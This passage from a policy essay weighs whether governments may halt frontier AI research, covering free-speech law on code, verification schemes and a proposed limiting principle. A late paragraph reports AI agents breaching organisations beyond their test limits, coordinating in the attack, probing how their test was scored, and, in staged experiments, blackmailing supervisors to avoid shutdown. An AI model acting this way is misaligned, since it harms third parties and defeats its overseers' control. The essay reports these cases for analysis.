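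Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known case on code. He had written an encryption algorithm, Snuffle, as an academic project. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to export it. Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it. A district court agreed in 1996 that code could be speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him on source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The ruling never became a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then loosened its export rules.

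Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They liken weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, and they read the Ninth Circuit as having denied protection to object code. This overstates the ruling, because the Snuffle case involved only source code and the panel left open whether object code is protected. The legal status of weights is therefore less settled than they suggest.

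In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A researcher who publishes code therefore has a constitutional claim but may still lose if the code is dangerous enough.

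Courts have often sided with the government since then. One refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software, who had argued that code is speech. Others have upheld restrictions on software that helps people make untraceable guns. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

### How US courts would probably treat three kinds of halt

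The test a court applies to a restriction on speech depends on whether the restriction singles out a subject. A rule against loud amplifiers in a park after ten at night is content-neutral, because it applies whatever the speaker is talking about. The government only has to show that such a rule is substantially related to an important interest, a test called intermediate scrutiny. A rule against showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based. It faces strict scrutiny, a test that few rules pass. The government must prove a compelling interest and tailor the rule narrowly to it.

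A cap on training computation has the best prospects in court. It applies whatever the model is for, and a court might treat it as a limit on industrial conduct that raises no speech question. If a court did find that the cap restricted speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, and Mark and Scher reasonably expect them to accept preventing an AI catastrophe too.

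They are less comfortable with an outright moratorium, which might look like censorship if courts decided that the First Amendment protects AI development. A licensing system would be safer if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would do badly on this test because it sets no date by which developers could expect a licence.

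A ban on research into better algorithms would be harder to defend, because it singles out a subject. Under a rule like MIRI's, people could write code that predicts the shapes of proteins but not code that makes a general-purpose model learn much faster. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny where the ban covered code, notes or lectures, and treat only running experiments as conduct.

The government's most useful precedent would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a law against this without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a danger can be compelling while still speculative, though they think judges may find the loss of control over AI too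 abstract and respond better to the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons. However, the precedent fits an algorithm ban poorly. The case concerned help for particular organisations, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. MIRI's draft would stop a lecturer from teaching a prohibited method to anyone.

A ban on publishing would be the least likely to survive in court. American courts presume that prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before it happens, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher expect a court to hold a secrecy regime for AI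 research to this standard. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet seen AI cause destruction comparable to a nuclear explosion. A forecast of such destruction is a weak basis for an injunction under Stewart's test, even if most experts share it.

The nearest precedent for such an order involves the hydrogen bomb. Under the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a classified document. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. In *United States v. Progressive*, a district court in Wisconsin stopped publication, reasoning that the First Amendment could not protect information destructive enough to end both life and free speech. The government dropped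 the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information. No higher court ruled on the injunction, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Defenders of a halt can cite *Progressive* for the principle that a sufficiently terrible danger justifies censorship, but the censorship in that case quickly failed. A method for training AI would be even harder to contain, because it may amount to a few lines of code that many people could use. Few people who read about the hydrogen bomb had the plutonium or enriched uranium they would need to act on the information.

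The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies order patent applicants not to disclose, publish or even use their inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. But a researcher can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Congress could instead punish people after they publish. Prosecutors rarely bring such cases over nuclear secrets, partly because a public trial may confirm the leaked information or reveal more of it.

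### Research rights in other countries and a "right to compute"

Other legal systems protect research explicitly. Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares research and teaching free, so a German researcher could challenge a ban on an experiment without first proving that the experiment is a form of speech. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint". Article 15(3) of the UN's International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. The United States signed the covenant but never ratified it.

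None of these rights is absolute. The EU Charter permits limits that are set out in law, preserve the essence of the right and are proportionate to a legitimate public aim. The covenant permits limits that promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The Basic Law lists no permitted limits on research, so the legislature must justify any limit by another constitutional value, such as the protection of life. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a genetic engineering law that burdened researchers. The court reasoned that the legislature had a special duty of care while scientists could not yet determine the long-term consequences. Stewart's test requires near certainty of harm, whereas the German court treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. A European government would probably find it harder to deny that a halt restricts a basic right, but easier to justify the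 restriction.

Some American states have meanwhile considered protecting computing itself. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. According to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), new AI regulations there must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and a developer can invoke it without showing that any speech is at stake. The law also requires companies to provide a way to shut a system down and return control to humans, and to review risks every year. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that wants Michigan to copy Montana, reported early in 2026 that Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering similar bills. Some New Hampshire legislators wanted to put the right in the state constitution.

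A state law of this kind would not block a federal halt, because valid federal law overrides it. It could seriously obstruct a halt imposed by a state, which in practice would have to produce its evidence. A defender of the halt might still meet the test, because if a training run really might kill everyone, preventing it is about as compelling a public-safety interest as one could name.

### How inspectors would check

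Enforcing a limit on research would require some way of catching people who broke it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods but takes no position on which research to prohibit. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five concern the use of known chips, and three would limit the spread of dangerous models and techniques. He considers some far from ready and concedes that others may prove undesirable.

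Whistleblowing is among the least intrusive ways to detect banned research. Scher's model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Only people who chose to come forward would deal with the inspectors, although their colleagues might reasonably feel watched.

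Many researchers would in practice have to give interviews. Inspectors would question people who had worked on restricted or neighbouring topics to find out whether they had continued after the ban. Under MIRI's draft, officials from the United States and China could conduct these interviews, and someone from the researcher's own government might sit in to prevent misconduct. A computer scientist in Ohio could have to explain her current project to a Chinese official. Governments could also monitor whether such people had jobs. Scher's catalogue goes further and includes lie detectors (whose reliability he admits scientists have not established), searches of homes and computers under international warrants, and sting operations in which officials pretend to recruit for an illegal project.

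Employees of declared organisations would face the closest supervision. Auditors might work in their offices full time, software might monitor their work devices, and an AI system might scan their code for signs of prohibited research. They might also have to register research plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. In the strictest version, they would work in secure rooms without their phones.

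Under MIRI's draft, inspections would apply to computing clusters with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun the operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If they suspected a secret site, the host government would have to let them in within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile inspect anyone leaving. The draft allows at most 20 of these surprise inspections per country each year.

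Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups that such measures might affect. The table matches their estimates to the methods.

| Method | Whom it would touch | Rough number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and employment monitoring | Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000, of whom a few hundred may be critical |
| The same methods, used more widely | People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
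| Monitoring of chip design and manufacture | Employees of the main hardware companies | 1 million |
| Searches for unknown projects | People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions |
| Inspection of computing sites | Owners and staff of clusters above the limit | Very few private individuals |
| Scanning of prompts and answers | Users of AI models on monitored chips | Everyone who uses the main AI services |

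Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter, which is few enough to make monitoring practical. The small number should only partly reassure people who don't work in AI, because one of his methods would scan their use of AI models too. Automated classifiers would check everything that users type into the models and everything the models produce for signs of prohibited research. AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses, but under this scheme they would have to prove to outside inspectors that they scanned comprehensively. Scher expects AI systems to take over research from people, which would make this method more important.

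To enforce a ban on research, a government would have to watch researchers as well as inspect buildings. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size at which MIRI's inspections would begin, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

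A ban would be enforced partly through fear of punishment. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. The same fear could easily drive people out of lawful work that looked similar. Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods to carry out political repression and suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do damage by applying them badly.

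### Whether a lasting halt needs a police state

Two critics argued in 2023 that a long halt would require much more surveillance than this. The AI researcher Nora Belrose warned that enforcing a worldwide moratorium would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She counted such tyranny as an existential catastrophe. She left the detailed case to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*.

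Barnett doubted that anything short of a world government could enforce the agreement. A country that broke it and developed advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, and governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the reward for defecting is far smaller. In 2023, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations cost about $1 million, and he thought that this many might eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. Cheaper chips and better methods would bring this within reach of more and more people. Better methods come largely from small experiments and papers shared online, so stopping them would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

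He expected the damage to outlast the halt, much as decades of communist rule have left East Germans voting differently from West Germans. But he limited the conclusion to halts lasting more than a few decades, and called it uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He also accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, though he did not think the evidence showed that one was imminent.

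Jeffrey Heninger replied with the history of nuclear power. After 1978, the United States built no new nuclear power plants until 2023, because regulators tightened their requirements so much that new plants were no longer worth building. Research slowed even in other countries, while the rest of the economy went on growing. There was no nuclear war, economic collapse or Orwellian police state, which someone who learned of the halt in advance might have predicted. Heninger thinks AI could go the same way. Innovation depends on a few places with skilled people, investors and the rule of law, and when regulation breaks up one of these clusters, it does not usually reassemble in a more permissive country.

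Heninger's strongest point against Barnett is that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically once money and talent left the field. Barnett projected training costs from the rates of improvement before any halt, when the industry was booming. But Heninger's nuclear example makes his case look stronger than it is. A reactor is huge, and a regulator can stop one by withholding a permit, whereas two people with rented chips can work on an algorithm. His historical cases also last only about fifty years, so they are little evidence about a halt meant to last for centuries. He doubts that a police state would survive that long either, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping. The two men may not disagree much about a halt of twenty or thirty years.

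Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI address the same worry in "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?", a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, have used it on chemical weapons, and would gain very little power from one more ban. They also note that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their proposed ban would apply to governments too, so no state could keep superintelligence for itself.

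This is a good answer to the claim that any ban on a technology leads to tyranny. It is a weaker answer to complaints about inquiry and publication, because chemical weapons bans and nuclear treaties mainly restrict weapons and materials, while a ban on algorithm research would restrict what people write and teach. The reply's argument about timing is more persuasive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban adopted now need not intrude on ordinary people, since the most advanced AI still requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips. If research and chip development continue, they think meaningful AI work might be possible on a laptop in ten years. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for restricting research. They do not know whether governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

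Barnett and his opponents therefore agree that if methods keep improving, enforcement will eventually have to extend into people's homes or fail. MIRI would avoid this by supervising some tens of thousands of specialists now. A civil libertarian may still object that this would certainly burden the specialists in order to prevent surveillance that is only predicted.

Scher and colleagues also argue that doing nothing carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than a halt does. They concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. But if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence, with hardly any public oversight. A halt would give societies time to prepare institutions that could check such power.

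The argument fits poorly with MIRI's other views. Superintelligence can make a handful of people all-powerful only if it obeys them, and MIRI thinks developers are not on course to achieve that. It considers extinction more likely than a tyranny of engineers. The argument should carry more weight with Barnett, who expects AI systems to turn out fairly well behaved and so has more reason to worry about whom they will obey. Even then, it supports some restriction on building superintelligence but does not establish that the restriction must cover research.

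### If the law restricts only large training runs

A halt confined to large training runs would remove the complaint about publication, as long as the law left papers and code alone. It would also remove most of the complaint about inquiry, since anyone could still propose a new kind of network, prove theorems about it and test it on a small cluster. Some questions would stay out of reach because, as Scher notes, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and only a bigger run can show whether they work. That would be a real loss to science, but most of the field would stay open to study, as physics would if physicists were refused a larger collider.

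How much research a pause restricts depends heavily on its drafting. The Sanders–Casar pause also covers modifying a model, so a graduate student who altered an openly released one to study how it works might break the law with a few hours of computing. MIRI's draft is harsher in most respects but more lenient on this point, since it would prohibit further training of existing models only above 10²³ operations. A law aimed at large runs should have a similar exemption for small modifications.

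The complaint about surveillance would still apply, but less strongly, because inspectors would watch a limited number of buildings, nearly all of them belonging to companies or other institutions. This kind of intrusion is familiar from other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. Data centres raise a further problem because they hold other people's information. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could see the training data from monitored runs, which might include medical and banking records. The draft would require logging and other safeguards, which the public would have to trust.

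A cap that leaves research unrestricted would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the authorities would have to keep lowering the cap for it to remain effective. Someone who opposes any limit on research can consistently support a training cap for a few years, but probably not the decades-long halt that MIRI has in mind.

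## The reply that existential risk is a special case

Defenders of a halt answer both objections by arguing that existential risk is a special case, and the most careful of them concede that governments should rarely stop research. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the bar for state intervention should not be low, but that superintelligence "easily clears any reasonable bar".

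Scher and colleagues also say that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception here because many experts see roughly a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison supports strict rules more clearly than it supports a halt, since nuclear regulators license the reactors that meet their standards. Scher and colleagues would answer that no AI company could meet such a standard, because nobody, including the regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence.

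Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, made this case in June 2026 in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. In office he thought nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humanity, and he now puts superintelligence on the same scale. He expects a superintelligent system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. He also recalls that some physicists on the wartime bomb project feared a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but went ahead after calculating that the danger was negligible. AI scientists, by contrast, now report that they can see no way to control a system more intelligent than people, he says.

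Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, relies more on precedent in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He notes that 98% of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that Britain set standards for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the 1990s. He wants to target rules at the most powerful models and leave useful applications free to grow.

### A rule that could exclude other cases

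None of these writers states a limiting principle, meaning a rule that says why a government may stop research in this case and not in the next one. Without such a rule, people could easily come to remember "superintelligence is special" as "whatever frightens experts is special". But their arguments suggest one. A government may halt a line of research only if:

1. the harm would be human extinction or something equally permanent, so that nobody could learn from the mistake and do better next time;
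2. it would fall on people who never agreed to take the risk;
3. informed experts give it a non-trivial probability;
4. no milder measure would bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

The first condition explains why trial and error, which Bailey recommends for AI, might be the wrong method. Drug regulators learned from thalidomide, and engineers learn from plane crashes, because humanity survived those disasters. The condition also excludes nearly all the science that has alarmed people.

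The consent condition excludes much less. It separates a dangerous experiment from mountaineering, where climbers accept the risk themselves, but almost any large technology puts bystanders at risk without their consent. A halt also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients whose treatment arrives ten years late.

American officials already use the term "non-trivial" in biology, vague as it sounds. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets the test as whether scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect a bad outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, though the test excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. A rule for AI could adopt this wording, with the advantage that it would depend on what experts in general think rather than on whether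 one eminent person is worried.

The requirement that no milder measure would do is the hardest to satisfy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four futures and find an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one that ends in a halt. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett who criticised long pauses.) The futures they reject are light regulation much like today's, an American national project that races to dominate AI, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. Strict domestic licensing is not among the four, but Scher and colleagues reject it elsewhere because they think regulators would not know what to approve. If they are right, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a halt.

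MIRI's own work also describes something milder than a halt. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop AI development on demand, and they think this should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need to use it yet. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and chips and methods will spread in the meantime. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared waiting to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. This is a reasonable argument for stopping early but a weaker one for stopping for decades, and Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. A government that took the fourth condition seriously would begin with the shorter pause and extend it only if the evidence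 required it.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They found that the hot gas would always lose more energy as radiation than the fusing nitrogen would release. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

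In the weeks after Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the fear met the first three conditions. It failed the fourth because a few physicists could settle most of the question with little more than pencil and paper. The principle would therefore have justified delaying the explosion until somebody had done the calculation, but never stopping the calculation itself. Any halt based on this principle should protect research that might show that the danger isn't real.

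The AI case is harder than Browne suggests. His contrast between the two groups of scientists is too neat, because nobody has calculated the chance of an AI takeover and obtained a frightening answer. AI scientists have arguments, laboratory observations and professional judgement, but no equation comparable to the nitrogen calculation. They are still roughly where the physicists were in the summer of 1942, and they could remain there for decades. If they can only learn to control advanced systems by building them, as many in the industry believe, a halt would also delay the knowledge needed to lift it.

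The physicists seem to have wanted far better odds than AI developers now accept. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later disputed that anyone had worked with such a figure. Even so, Compton thought it a sensible limit during a war against a state he believed might build the bomb first.

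### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on a machine that would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. After members of the public asked whether it might destroy the planet, the laboratory's director commissioned four physicists to examine three possibilities. The machine might create a black hole that consumed the Earth, a change in the structure of empty space that spread at the speed of light, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more strangelets.

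The physicists had theoretical reasons to dismiss all three, but their most accessible argument was based on observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years with comparable or greater energies without destroying it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published similar reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. The second estimated that cosmic rays had already repeated the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth alone. It also addressed a gap in the argument, which is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even the fast black holes and have still survived.

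Colliders pass the tests about permanence and consent but fail the one about probability, because the relevant experts almost unanimously considered the danger negligible and could show why. The principle therefore permits colliders to run, which is the right result.

### Gene drives and mirror bacteria

A gene drive is an engineered piece of DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Once released, a gene drive could cross borders without anyone's permission, and it might be impossible to undo.

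Gene drives fail the first condition because it requires an outcome that is irreversible and prevents people from learning from the mistake. If it required only irreversibility, gene drives would come close to satisfying the whole principle, because many ecologists would assign a non-trivial probability to some permanent change in an ecosystem. But if a mosquito species disappeared and this turned out badly, people would still be around to notice and to forbid the next release. Milder measures are also available, such as cage trials and drives designed to die out after a few generations. A country might still have good reasons to refuse a release, but the argument against superintelligence would not be one of them.

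Mirror bacteria, by contrast, probably satisfy all four conditions if scientists' warnings about them are right. They would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life, and nobody has yet made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human immune systems might not recognise such bacteria and that viruses and other natural enemies could not keep them in check. They recommended that nobody create them unless new evidence showed them to be safe, and American policy already bars federal money for making them. The principle seems more credible for covering mirror bacteria too, since a rule that covered only AI would look like an excuse. A critic could call this the start of the slope, but one more halt, to research that hardly anyone wants to do, is far short of the general retreat predicted in the precedent objection.

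### Stretching the word "existential"

Politicians use "existential" for climate change, immigration and their opponents' election victories. A limiting principle will not restrain anyone if its central word can mean "very bad", and some supporters of a halt already stretch it. Browne argues for a ban partly because superintelligence would compromise British sovereignty, but many survivable things could do that too. Scher and colleagues write that people may support their agreement even if they don't worry about losing control of AI, and suggest that world leaders might require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting it.

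A halt adopted to prevent extinction could continue because of unemployment. The data-centre bill, S. 4214, has the same fault. Legislators could avoid it by tying the end of the halt only to the danger that justified it.

### Very small probabilities of enormous harm

Another difficulty comes from the arithmetic of expected harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In 1999 three physicists, in a separate study of the Brookhaven collider, put an upper limit of about 1 in 50 million on the chance of a catastrophe. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out in 2004 that this was less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people alive, the limit allowed an expected toll of up to 120 deaths:

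6,000,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 120.

No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. (Kent's point concerned what the limit by itself could prove. The true risk may well have been zero.)

The numbers become much larger if future generations count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million people. Almost any research could have a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to extinction through some chain of events, so a government could use this arithmetic to justify stopping almost any of it. Philosophers call the general problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed thief who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet.

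Tiny probabilities are also unreliable. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed why in a paper on the collider reviews. A safety argument might be wrong, so the real risk is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in ten thousand that disaster follows if it is, the chance that both happen is one in ten million, a hundred times the risk the argument implied. American scientists made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

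The limiting principle avoids Pascal's mugging because it sets a minimum probability instead of multiplying probability by the size of the harm. Any minimum is arbitrary, but the probabilities in the cases above are so far apart that the exact figure hardly matters. The upper limit on the risk from the Brookhaven collider was about 1 in 50 million, while typical estimates for AI are a few per cent, so a minimum of one in a thousand would separate them. For anyone who accepts those estimates, this also answers the charge that fear of AI is a Pascal's mugging.

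### Sunstein's critique of precaution

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that society should act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to pursue an activity to prove that it is safe.

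The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle cannot guide anybody, because precautions carry risks of their own. Keeping a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. A principle that forbids all serious risks therefore forbids both selling the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they concentrate on whichever danger is easiest to picture.

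His argument also applies to a halt on AI, which would delay medical research and might delay defences against pandemics. On Thiel's or Matthew Barnett's view, a halt could also help bring about a lasting tyranny. Someone who says "we can't take the chance" has to explain why these chances are acceptable.

But Sunstein also proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases in which the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a reliable probability. A government may then guard against the worst case, provided that it considers the cost and checks that the precaution does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. This is close to the special-case reply, and the last proviso should be added as a fifth condition. A halt of a few years on large training runs could probably satisfy it. MIRI's full agreement would be less likely to, because it would monitor researchers and last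 indefinitely, and its defenders would need evidence to answer the warnings about tyranny.

### Whether the fear is still speculative

In November 2026 Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* that the median AI researcher in surveys by the research group AI Impacts sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question described the outcome. About 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

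Other estimates differ widely, partly because they are estimates of different things. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives a figure from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. The lowest estimates come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that included specialists in AI risk and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

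| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% or 10% (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
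| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |

These numbers are opinions. The collider limits came from the age of the Moon and the energy of cosmic rays, but no comparable data support a 10% chance of AI takeover. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, makes this complaint in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of WIRED interviews. She says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete dangers, such as putting AI models into nuclear operations, need rigorous assessment.

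Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build guardrails into AI as they did with earlier machines. According to TVW, he told an interviewer that the biggest danger is a few companies controlling AI and, through it, what everyone reads and hears. A halt could make that danger worse if it protected the leading companies.

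Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* recommends the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as a highly knowledgeable critic of AI. He has spent years arguing that language models are unreliable and overrated, and he wrote in 2023 that he worried less about superintelligence than about mediocre AI with too much power over the world. Yet he signed the pause letter that year. Someone with his views can consistently support a pause but can't defend it with the special-case reply, because humanity would survive most of the harms he has in mind.

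Incidents in 2026 have made the fear less speculative than it was when Bailey and LeCun first dismissed it. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Earlier evidence came mostly from staged experiments, such as those in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors who planned to shut them down.

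Sceptics can fairly answer that OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, and that none of the systems tried to take power from humanity. People also discovered the breaches, contained them and learned from them, which is how trial and error should work. The incidents still support one important part of the argument for a halt, which is that capable systems sometimes go beyond the limits set for them without being told to, and cooperate in doing so. They provide much less evidence about whether a more capable system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

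The survey medians and these incidents together probably meet the probability condition. AI researchers in general seem to expect catastrophe with a non-trivial likelihood, by the standard in the American biology policy. LeCun's disagreement doesn't change that, just as one physicist's alarm would not have been enough to show that the colliders were dangerous. The more serious dispute is whether anything short of a halt would work, and the existing controls on dangerous research are directly relevant to it.

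### How the existing controls work

The other half of the special-case reply is that governments already restrict dangerous research and science has survived. Scher tells people who call a ban on AI research crazy that it is "only a little crazy", and cites the conventions on biological and chemical weapons along with nuclear secrecy. But most existing controls regulate how scientists work, not what they try to find out.

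The American rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that could do the most harm, are a good example. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress ordered health officials in 1996 to list these agents and regulate their transfer, then tightened the rules after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001. A laboratory must now register with the government before working with a listed agent, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* explains that the law excludes "restricted persons", including people with certain criminal records and foreign nationals from designated countries. The laboratory must also write security and safety plans, keep an inventory, admit inspectors and report any loss or release.

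A registered laboratory can then study almost anything about anthrax or Ebola. A few experiments need advance approval, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to the drugs doctors use against it. The list also covers synthetic DNA that could produce a listed virus, but only if the DNA is a whole genome. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies this limitation as a gap.

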